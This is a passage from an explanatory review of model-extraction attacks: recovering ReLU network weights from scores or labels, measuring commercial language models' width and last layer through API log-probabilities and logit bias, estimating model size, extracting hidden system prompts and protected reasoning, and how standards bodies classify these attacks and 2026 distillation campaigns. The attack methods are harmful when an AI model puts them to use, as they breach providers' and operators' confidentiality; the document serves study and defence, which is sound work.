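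A neuron that is always active contributes to the next layer, so if the attacker leaves it out, every calculation about that layer is slightly wrong. Leaving out a neuron that is always inactive does no harm, because it contributes nothing. Ito and colleagues left one always-active neuron out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but then the error levelled off. Waiting for the neuron to switch would take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth, so in their view the 2025 attack is not always polynomial.

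They also proposed a remedy. For any *x* between −10 and 10, the neuron max(0, *x* + 100) equals *x* + 100, so its ReLU has no effect. The neuron's weights therefore combine with those of the next layer, and the attacker can solve for the combination using bends that the next layer's neurons cause. If several neurons are always active, their individual weights stay unknown, but the attacker can still reproduce their joint effect. In tests on networks with up to 13 such neurons in one layer, this worked almost perfectly. The copy is wrong only on inputs that make one of these neurons inactive, which are assumed to be extremely rare. However, the tests also assumed that the attacker could locate every bend without numerical error.

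### From theory to trained networks

Ito, Miura and Todo dropped that assumption in September 2026, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They published the first complete black-box attack that uses only labels against trained deep ReLU networks. Their four target networks had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Two were trained to recognise digits and two to recognise clothing.

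Their main advance was a way to find signs without further queries. A neuron's weights help determine the direction of the decision boundary only when the neuron is active. Over many bends, the angle between the neuron's signature and the boundary therefore varies more on the active side. In a test with error-free data on a wider network, with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method found the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons using 50 bends per neuron. The walking method found 337 using the same bends.

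The complete attack also had to reject false signatures. Some came from deeper neurons, as with logits, and others from stretches of the decision boundary that looked like a neuron's own boundary. The attack recovered every neuron in all four networks except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies chose the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 inputs. These inputs were random noise, so the figures do not measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on pictures of real digits or shirts.

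A month earlier, in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had described a faster way to sort bends by neuron. For a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, they estimated that the 2025 method would need 2.7 billion comparisons, taking about 1,479 hours, to sort 300,000 bends from the second layer. Their test compares only the four directions in which the decision boundary runs around a pair of bends. It cut the time for that layer to 4.2 hours, using 1.8 billion queries. They recovered the signatures of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third, but not the signs.

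Chen and colleagues also attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Convolutional networks apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so bends caused by different neurons can all help reveal the same weights. LeNet-5 also uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. The attack recovered both convolutional layers from labels alone, but did not extend to the fully connected layers that follow.

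| Attack | Target | Answers used | Queries | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 hidden layer of 128 | raw output | 3 million | under an hour |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 hidden layers of 8, digits | raw output | 300 million | 1 h 47 min |
| The same | 8 hidden layers of 8, objects | raw output | 930 million | 19.5 h |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | labels | 2.1 billion | 12.7 h |
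| Ito, Miura and Todo | 4 hidden layers of 16, digits | labels | 5.3 billion | 2 min, after collecting bends |
| The same | 6 hidden layers of 16, digits | labels | 106 billion | over an hour, after collecting bends |

The last network in the table has about 14,000 parameters, a seventh as many as the first, but copying it took about 36,000 times as many queries. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction in 2016. At that price, copying the first network would cost about $300 and the last about $10.6 million. An operator might also notice a customer who sent 106 billion queries.

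### What the attacker has to know

These attacks on fully connected networks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, including the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. They also assume that the target accepts any real numbers as inputs, calculates with high precision (typically 64-bit arithmetic), and uses ReLUs for all its hidden neurons.

Few commercial services would meet all of these conditions. If the hospital used a small ReLU network, rounding its scores to two decimal places would erase most of the tiny differences that the logit attacks measure. The label attacks don't need scores, but they require inputs placed very precisely on either side of a boundary, which a service that accepts only whole-number pixel values would not allow. The hospital could also keep the number of layers secret.

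The only assumption that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered fundamental is that the neurons' function consists of straight pieces. Leaky ReLU also meets this condition. It multiplies negative totals by a small fraction instead of replacing them with zero, so an inactive neuron still passes on a weak signal. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues adapted the label attack to Leaky ReLU. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU, though Leaky ReLU did not do better in every layer or network. Their program read the target's gradients, internal values and true weights at several stages, so this was not a black-box attack. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that are not made of straight pieces, and these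 attacks do not apply to them.

### Hard in theory, possible in practice

In 1994 Fefferman proved that the outputs of a network built from sigmoids, the S-shaped function in logistic regression, determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the neurons. The proof does not establish how many queries it takes to recover them. The original weights of a ReLU network cannot be identified, because reordering its neurons and rescaling their weights can leave the outputs unchanged. An attacker who sees only labels faces a further ambiguity. Biswas and colleagues point out that adding the same quantity to every class's score, even a quantity that depends on the input, never changes which class scores highest.

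Recovering any network that behaves identically is a more modest goal, but even this can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues proved that for some networks the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width. For example, a network with 20 inputs might return zero unless every input falls within one particular tenth of its range. The exception could be in any of 10²⁰ places, and a query that misses it rules out only one.

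The successful attacks do not contradict this result, because it concerns the worst case. Nobody trained the digit classifiers to hide an exception in a tiny region of their input space, and most of their neurons switch often enough for a random search to find them. The neurons that almost never switch are a mild version of the same problem, which the attacks avoid by not requiring exact functional equivalence. A copy that leaves out a neuron active on one input in a million will rarely give a different answer from the original.

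Jagielski and colleagues also proved that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has both sets of weights. This affects how far anyone can verify an extraction. Researchers usually compare answers for a sample of inputs instead, but matching answers are weak evidence that the weights match. When Biswas and colleagues stopped their program from reading the target's weights during the search for signs, it got more signs wrong, yet the finished copies still agreed with the target on most inputs. Ito, Miura and Todo could make a stronger claim because they had trained the targets themselves and could compare the recovered weights with the true ones. After they corrected for order and scale, the largest difference for any hidden neuron was less than a hundred-thousandth of the length of its weight vector.

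An attacker who recovers a model's weights has turned black-box access into something close to white-box access. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov mention two ways this could harm people whose data went into the model. The attacker may be able to reconstruct recognisable pictures of people from a face recogniser's training data, or retrieve credit card numbers from a language model's training text. The networks in these experiments were trained mostly on digits, clothes, animals and vehicles, so extracting their weights did not expose anyone's personal data.

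## What can be learned about a commercial language model through its API?

The attacks on ReLU networks do not work on commercial language models, but the last step of a language model is a plain matrix multiplication. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used this to measure the width of five OpenAI models and copy the last layer of two. Providers then restricted their APIs, and today an outsider can learn little beyond an estimate of a model's size.

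### How the logits give away the width

Before its last layer, a language model has condensed the whole prompt into a list of numbers, **h**, whose length is the model's width. The last layer multiplies **h** by a matrix **W**, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is the list of logits, **z**:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The 4,096 numbers in **h** determine all 32,000 logits, so the logits can't vary freely.

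Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. Three prompts produce these logits:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Row C is 0.8 times row A plus 0.4 times row B. For token 1, for example, 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of rows A and B, because **W** has only two columns to mix. An attacker who doesn't know the width can keep adding prompts until new rows are all mixtures of earlier ones. The number of independent rows is then the width.

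Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture of the others. Attackers therefore calculate the table's singular values, which measure how far its rows spread in each independent direction. For the table above, they are 9.16, 3.02 and 0. Two are above zero, so the width is two. If rounding had changed the first number in row C to 2.01, the last singular value would be 0.007, still tiny compared with the other two.

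Carlini and colleagues estimate a model's width by finding the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. On five of six open models, the estimate was within about one of the true width. The exception was the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a width of 768, but the method gave 757. They examined the model and found that it uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation also yields a version of **W**. In the example, the attacker can use rows A and B as the two columns of the matrix, which makes **h** for prompt C equal to (0.8, 0.4). But this choice is arbitrary. The attacker could replace the second column with the sum of both, (4, 3, 7, 5), and prompt C would then have an **h** of (0.4, 0.4). The logits come out the same either way. In general, for any invertible matrix **G** (one whose effect another matrix can undo),

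$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G})(\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{h})$$

An attacker cannot distinguish **W** from **WG**, however many queries they make. For LLaMA 7B, **W** contains 131 million numbers and **G** about 17 million, so the attacker learns most of the layer but not the coordinates in which the model stores it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that rounding weights to 4 or 8 bits, as providers commonly do, could remove this ambiguity, because only one version of the matrix would consist of properly rounded numbers. But finding that version is NP-hard in general.

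### Rebuilding the logits

No commercial API returned the full list of logits, so attackers had to reconstruct it. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a logit-bias option, which let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens by up to 100. Customers used this option to exclude certain words from a response or keep the model to a fixed format, but an attacker could use it to push any token into the top five and see its log-probability.

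A bias on one token changes every log-probability, because the probabilities must still add up to one. Attackers solved this problem by comparing each token with a reference token that they left unbiased. Renormalizing shifts both log-probabilities by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes the shift. Suppose the four-token model has the logits in row A, (1, 2, 3, 0), and its API returns only the two highest log-probabilities. Token 3 is the most likely, so it serves as the reference. To measure token 4, the attacker adds a bias of 10 to it. The API then returns −0.001 for token 4 and −7.001 for token 3. The difference is 7, and subtracting the bias of 10 leaves −3, so token 4's logit is 3 below token 3's.

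With five log-probabilities per answer, each query measures four tokens against the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. Finding only the width takes far fewer, because the logits of slightly more tokens than the width are enough. Carlini and colleagues saved more queries by using the bias to make the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthens the prompt by a token, which gives log-probabilities for a new prompt without another query.

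The attack would have worked even if the API had hidden log-probabilities. An attacker who sees only text can find the smallest bias that makes the model output a given token, which shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The most precise of these text-only methods took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned five log-probabilities.

### What the 2024 attacks recovered

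OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

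Extracting the last layers of ada and babbage cost $16 in total, reported in the paper's abstract as under $20. The abstract also gives an estimate of under $2,000 for the last layer of "gpt-3.5-turbo". That figure fits the instruct version, while the estimate for the 1106 version is four times as high. The researchers did not extract the last layer of either version, to protect the weights.

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. After the researchers allowed for the unknown matrix **G**, the copied weights of ada and babbage matched the real ones with a typical error below 0.0007. The researchers then deleted the data.

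Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract precise parameters from a deployed transformer. They took only the last layer, which in LLaMA 7B, for example, makes up about 2% of the model. They saw no immediate practical consequences, and the harm they discuss is to developers. They ask, for instance, whether losing a layer is any worse than what competitors can already do through distillation.

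Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta described the same weakness at almost the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a third version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They concluded that the true width was probably 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the measurement up. This is reasonable, though babbage-002's width of 1,536 shows that OpenAI does not always use powers of two. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most open models of that width are about that size.

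Unlike Carlini and colleagues, Finlayson and colleagues regard the leak as mostly useful. Each model's logits lie in a different space, so that space works as a signature. Customers could use it to check whether a provider is secretly serving somebody else's open model, or to find out what kind of change a provider has made. If the logits change but stay within the old space, **W** is probably the same, and the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

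### How providers changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper had proposed several defenses, including removing the logit-bias option, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or refusing queries that ask for both a bias and log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues agreed that removing the bias option would work, since nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it, but thought customers would lose a valuable feature.

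Ellis and colleagues report that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed the bias option and returned a log-probability only for the token produced. Some services are less strict, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) assumes that a user can realistically get the 20 highest scores from an API.

### Measuring the width one token at a time

Ellis and colleagues then showed that the restricted APIs still leak the width. Their attack, NightVision, works without a bias, so the attacker sees a token's log-probability only when the model produces that token. In the four-token example, each query would fill in one cell of the table. The attacker would have to repeat the prompts until several rows had the same columns filled in.

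With a real vocabulary, this takes a huge number of repetitions because nearly all tokens are extremely unlikely after an ordinary prompt. NightVision therefore uses prompts unlike normal text, which spread the probability over more tokens, and sets the temperature to 2 to even it out further. At the largest budget, the researchers collected a million answers to each of 20,000 prompts. They discarded the prompts and tokens that left gaps in the table, then looked for the same kind of drop as in 2024.

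The second half of the attack uses response times. Before a model can answer a very long prompt, it has to compare every token with the others in every layer. The time *T* this takes is approximately

$$T = \alpha + \beta \cdot L \cdot \ell^2 \cdot d$$

where *L* is the depth, ℓ the length of the prompt and *d* the width. The constants α and β depend on the hardware and software, and the attacker estimates them by timing open models whose depth is public. With the width from the first half of the attack, the only unknown is the depth.

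If the model has a standard design, its parameter count can be estimated from its width and depth. In a model built like Llama 3 8B, each layer has about 13 × *d*² parameters, where *d* is the width. A width of 4,096 and a depth of 32 give 7.0 billion. Two tables that translate between tokens and internal numbers add another billion for a vocabulary of 128,000, making 8 billion. An error in the width partly cancels, because a width estimate that is 20% too high makes the depth estimate 17% too low. The layers' parameter count is then 20% too high instead of 44%.

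Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The width estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exact and twelve were within 10%, but estimates for some models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families were off by between 49% and 64%. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and size were off by about 53% on average, so a model with 10 billion parameters might be estimated at anywhere from 5 to 15 billion. These figures assume that the attacker already has an accurate width. When the researchers used NightVision's own width estimates, the average error in size was about 65%. For smaller models, the error in size was often more than 100%.

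For models with billions of parameters, the attack needs more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens, and typically about 4 × 10¹¹. At one dollar per million tokens, a typical attack would cost $400,000. It would also take 10 billion requests of about 40 tokens each, or nearly four months at a thousand requests a second. Any provider that limits or monitors heavy use could stop it. NightVision shows that withdrawing the bias option did not fully hide the width, but few people would pay that much for an estimate that may be wrong by a quarter.

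The timing half is far cheaper, using 10 million tokens, or $10 at the same price. But the researchers timed models on their own machines and have not tried the attack on commercial services. A commercial provider might use different hardware, spread one model over many chips, or process several customers' requests together, and each of these would change the constants. Even in the researchers' tests, the Qwen 3.5 models followed a different line from the rest.

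### Estimating size from memorised text

One can also estimate a model's size from ordinary text answers, because larger models memorise more. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models short fragments of famous works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. The test uses fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, taken from 37 works. Its 123,000 prompts total only a few million tokens, so it costs a few dollars, whereas NightVision costs hundreds of thousands.

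Nikolić reduced each model's hundreds of accuracy figures to a single score and fitted a curve relating that score to parameter count. The fit used 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, all of them dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. The score accounted for 95% of the variation in size on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.95). When Nikolić predicted each model's size from a curve fitted to the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size.

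Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Unlike dense models, they use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can look smaller than they are. Since nobody outside the companies knows which commercial models have this design, Nikolić gives only lower bounds on their size. Each bound is the higher of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly outperforms. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, every bound was correct, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For 21 closed models, they ranged from 2 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 nano to 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6.

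These results depend on the assumptions that famous texts appear about equally often in every developer's training data, and that size affects the score more than anything else that differs between models, such as the length of training. In partial support of the first assumption, Nikolić found that the 37 works fall in much the same order of difficulty for different models, with an average correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.428 for four obscure texts. But a developer that trained on all the classics twice as often as its rivals would raise its model's accuracy on all of them and hardly change the order. The method also fails if later training has made a model forget these texts or refuse to quote them.

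Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tests models on facts instead of wording. A fact such as the founding year of a little-known museum can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model has to use parameters to store it. Li asked models 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, removed flawed questions, and compared the scores of 93 open models with their sizes. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters (R² = 0.91).

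This relationship makes the size estimates very sensitive to small changes in the score, since a difference of 5 points roughly doubles the estimate. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two faults. Contrary to the paper's description, the code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. They had little confidence in the new figure either, and took the drop as evidence that the method was unreliable.

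Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives a range for each model. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval may still be too narrow, because only a couple of the open models used for the fit have more than a trillion parameters. Refusals can also distort the estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer model refusing questions more often.

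For several commercial models, the two methods give very different answers:

| Model | Nikolić: lower bound | Nikolić: estimate from the curve | Li: estimate and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4) |

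Li's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is for the model with extended reasoning turned on, while Nikolić required it to be off. Nikolić's lower bounds are compatible with Li's estimates, but his curve implies that Claude Opus 4.6 is seven times as large as GPT-4.1, while Li's central estimates imply that GPT-4.1 is larger. If GPT-4.1 is a mixture-of-experts model, Nikolić's curve would understate its size, which could explain part of the difference. Differences in training data and willingness to answer could explain more of it. Nobody can say which estimate is closer without confirmation from the companies, as OpenAI gave in 2024.

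The parameter count is a company's secret, but the questions used to estimate it can also show whether a model has memorised facts about a particular person. In Li's test, 345 of the original 1,400 questions name a real computer scientist and ask what the person works on. The answers concern published work, so they are not very sensitive.

### Sampling settings and system prompts

Sampling settings are much easier to find than a model's size, because they predictably change how often each token appears. Suppose a model would produce one token 2.7 times as often as another at a temperature of 1, but the ratio in its actual output is 7.4. Since 7.4 is about 2.7 squared, the temperature must be 0.5. Naseh and colleagues, who published the temperature formula in 2023, put the cost of recovering the settings at between 80 cents and 40 dollars for each of four versions of GPT-3.

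A hidden system prompt influences the probability of every token that follows it, so those probabilities contain information about its wording. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from next-token probabilities. It recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly from an open Llama 2 model. This method needs full lists of probabilities, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that these become much cheaper to collect once someone has mapped the space in which a model's outputs lie.

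If an API returns only text, an attacker can try to get the model to repeat its instructions, but the model may invent some or all of what it repeats. A leaked system prompt exposes the operator's commercial work and possibly its secret safety rules. If the hidden text came from another user, that user would bear the loss.

### What remains out of reach

None of these attacks recovers a production transformer beyond its last layer. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they saw no obvious way to go deeper, because the earlier layers are not linear. Researchers have since made progress on the inner parts of transformers, but only by giving the attacker access that no ordinary API provides.

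*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention, one of those inner parts, in a simplified setting, and describes the results as having no immediate implications. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) targets the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters. Because these layers use smooth functions with no kinks to search for, the attack measures how the output curves. In small image classifiers, 8,193 queries revealed the directions of a layer's incoming weights with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But the attacker had to feed numbers directly into the layer and read the numbers that came out.

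The most complete result dates from early December 2026. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a whole transformer block, consisting of an attention layer, a feed-forward layer and the steps that connect them. The largest block had just over a million parameters, and the attack used fewer than half as many queries as there were parameters. The attack also worked when the target calculated in the low-precision formats that commercial models use, and the copy's outputs then had errors of less than 1%.

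The blocks were artificial, and the attacker knew their exact layout. Zheng and colleagues also mention a parallel attack by Lin and colleagues that reaches through several layers, but only in small artificial models and with high-precision arithmetic. In both attacks, the model's output is its internal lists of numbers, which the attacker can read. Zheng and colleagues' attacker can also choose any input numbers. A customer of a commercial API has to pick tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gets back text, perhaps with a few log-probabilities. Commercial models stack dozens of such blocks, so the customer can't directly set an inner block's input or see its output.

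## Why is this usually classed as a security problem, and why do some standards call it privacy?

The attacks described so far can recover values such as a layer's width or a sampling temperature, nearly all of which a company knew and chose not to disclose. Losing such secrets is a familiar security problem. But NIST, the US standards agency, lists model extraction under privacy, alongside attacks that reveal whose medical records were used to train a model.

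The hospital agreed to hand out its classifier's scores but not its weights, so an impostor who solves for the weights breaches confidentiality, even without breaking into anything.

The damage is usually measured in money. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Intellectual Property Theft* describes economic harm to the model's owner, because anyone with a stolen copy can use it without limit and without paying. *LLM10*, an entry in an older list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, also lists damage to the owner's reputation and competitive position.

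Copying a simple model can save money. Tramèr and colleagues needed 1,485 queries to copy the census model on Amazon, so a customer who expected to need more predictions than that would have saved on fees by extracting it. Nobody would attack a commercial language model that way to save money, because estimating its width alone, even roughly, can cost $400,000. People who want a cheap substitute copy its behaviour instead.

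### Theft and reconnaissance

Some attackers extract a model to use it, which is theft, and others to learn how it works so that they can deceive it, which is reconnaissance. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues observe in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), that extraction is often a step toward other attacks rather than the final goal.

Suppose a bank's fraud filter adds 0.5 for every $100 in a payment, 2 if the payee is new and 1 if it is night, then subtracts 4 and blocks any payment with a total above zero. A fraudster wants to send $500 to a new payee at night. The total is 2.5 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 1.5, so the filter would block it. If the fraudster knows the weights, they can work out that waiting until morning takes off 1 and reducing the payment to $390 takes off another 0.55. The total is then −0.05, and the payment goes through on the first attempt.

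Without the weights, the fraudster would have to experiment on the live filter, and the bank might notice. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for getting spam past a filter typically needed at least 9,000 queries. A copy lets the attacker experiment in private, because the rate limits, access controls and detection systems that protect the original model don't apply to a copy on the attacker's own computer. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* gives private experimentation as one of two reasons to worry about stolen parameters. The other is the theft itself.

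Attackers can sometimes do reconnaissance without extraction, because many applications run on the same few commercial models and share their weaknesses. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes attackers who use a model's ordinary API to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and then target other companies' applications built on the same model. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends limiting access and hiding confidence scores, but warns that this may not help if the attacker can practise on the same model or a similar one elsewhere.

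The two motives also lead to different victims. If a rival copies the bank's filter to avoid building one, the bank loses the advantage it paid for. If a fraudster copies it to get payments through, the bank's customers may lose their savings. This seriously harms individuals, but it isn't a loss of privacy, because the fraudster has learned about the filter, not about the customers.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

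The most prominent accusations of 2026 concern theft. On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

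The companies wanted particular skills, including step-by-step reasoning, software engineering, mathematics and legal work. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They object to its use on an industrial scale, in breach of the American companies' terms, to save much of the time and money needed to develop a leading model. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

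Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used the later data for updated versions of its models, but in that case the agencies' dates are wrong.

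Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that DeepSeek's campaign against Claude involved more than 150,000 exchanges. In some of them, Claude graded answers against set criteria, and such grades can be used to train another model. Ito and colleagues needed 106 billion queries to recover one small network from its labels. Distillation needs far fewer because each answer is a whole text and the new model's weights don't have to match the original's.

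OpenAI reported a different kind of loss on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Its models produce an internal record of how they work through a task, and OpenAI withholds this "protected reasoning" from customers. The people behind the campaign got models to reproduce it. The record can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and OpenAI says the record can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

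*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it stopped the campaign. The article also notes that OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot AI for a core part of the activity without publishing technical evidence.

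According to OpenAI, nobody compromised a database or gained direct access to stored user conversations. This doesn't rule out user information leaking by another route, but OpenAI reported no such leak. The campaign is therefore a clear case of a company losing secret information about its models without any reported loss of user data.

At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries, the report says, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict it in their terms. One US official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese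 models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters found many of its examples in published research. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. This could transfer some of o1's skill at the selected problems, but it didn't reveal o1's weights, width or depth. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

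Whether ordinary distillation breaches confidentiality is also debatable. OpenAI sends its models' answers to customers on purpose, so a customer who trains a rival model on them breaks the terms of use but doesn't uncover a secret. Obtaining the protected reasoning fits the description of a confidentiality breach better, because OpenAI had withheld it.

American officials and companies also call distillation a security problem in the sense of national security. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil gives China's AI industry lasting gains, just as AI is beginning to speed up its own development. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, also discusses national security and presents distillation as a safety issue. This concern is about what a rival country could do with the copied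 skills, and it would be the same if the model had no secrets left.

### Why NIST says "privacy"

Security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Vassilev and colleagues keep integrity and availability as categories of attack but replace confidentiality with "privacy compromise". For models that classify or predict, this category contains four attacks: model extraction, membership inference, data reconstruction (recovering the contents of training records) and property inference (estimating something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain diagnosis).

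Vassilev and colleagues explain that they use the word "privacy" because researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to apply it both to a model's secrets, such as its weights, and to the information about training data that its outputs may expose. Elsewhere in cybersecurity, "confidentiality" is the more common term. Vassilev and colleagues divide the category into data privacy attacks and model privacy attacks, and put extraction in the second group.

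A footnote in the 2025 taxonomy defines the privacy violation in model extraction as a loss of confidential information about the model. If the leak leads to "further privacy violations for individuals", such as identity theft, it may also count as a cybersecurity-related privacy event. The footnote takes that term from NIST's 2020 Privacy Framework, which describes privacy risk in terms of problems that individuals experience. Stealing the weights of the factory's pump model is therefore a "privacy compromise" in the 2025 taxonomy but creates no privacy risk under the 2020 framework. The two documents use "privacy" differently, and the footnote avoids a contradiction by distinguishing the loss of confidential model information from harm to individuals.

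The taxonomy is less consistent on generative AI. In their text, Vassilev and colleagues give model extraction as an example of a privacy attack on generative models, but they leave it out of their index of those attacks. The index includes prompt extraction, even though a company usually writes the system prompt, which may contain no personal information.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) are more direct about the mismatch. Their survey, *SoK*, covers 25 studies of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its decisions. They write that extraction strictly targets a model's confidentiality, not an individual's privacy. Thirteen of the studies still concern extraction, and they give three reasons for including it in a survey of privacy attacks: the existing literature usually treats extraction and privacy together, explanations directly help attackers extract models, and a copy can help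 with later attacks on personal data. Only the last reason involves individuals, and like NIST's footnote, it concerns a possible later event.

### How MITRE and OWASP sort the same attacks

MITRE also groups extraction with attacks on training data, but for a different reason. Its ATLAS heading, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, describes how the information gets out. Within that entry, MITRE connects privacy concerns with training data, which may identify people, and extraction with the theft of intellectual property. It likewise warns of privacy violations in *Invert AI Model*, the entry on reconstructing training data, but in *Extract AI Model* it mentions only intellectual-property theft and attackers' wish to avoid fees.

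MITRE and NIST also define extraction somewhat differently. MITRE describes an attacker who collects a model's answers and trains a separate model to imitate it. For NIST, Vassilev and colleagues define extraction as obtaining information about a model's architecture and parameters, whether by algebra, by machine learning or through side channels such as electromagnetic emissions. Distillation without permission fits MITRE's description closely. Measuring the width of an OpenAI model fits NIST's definition but not MITRE's, because it doesn't produce a working copy.

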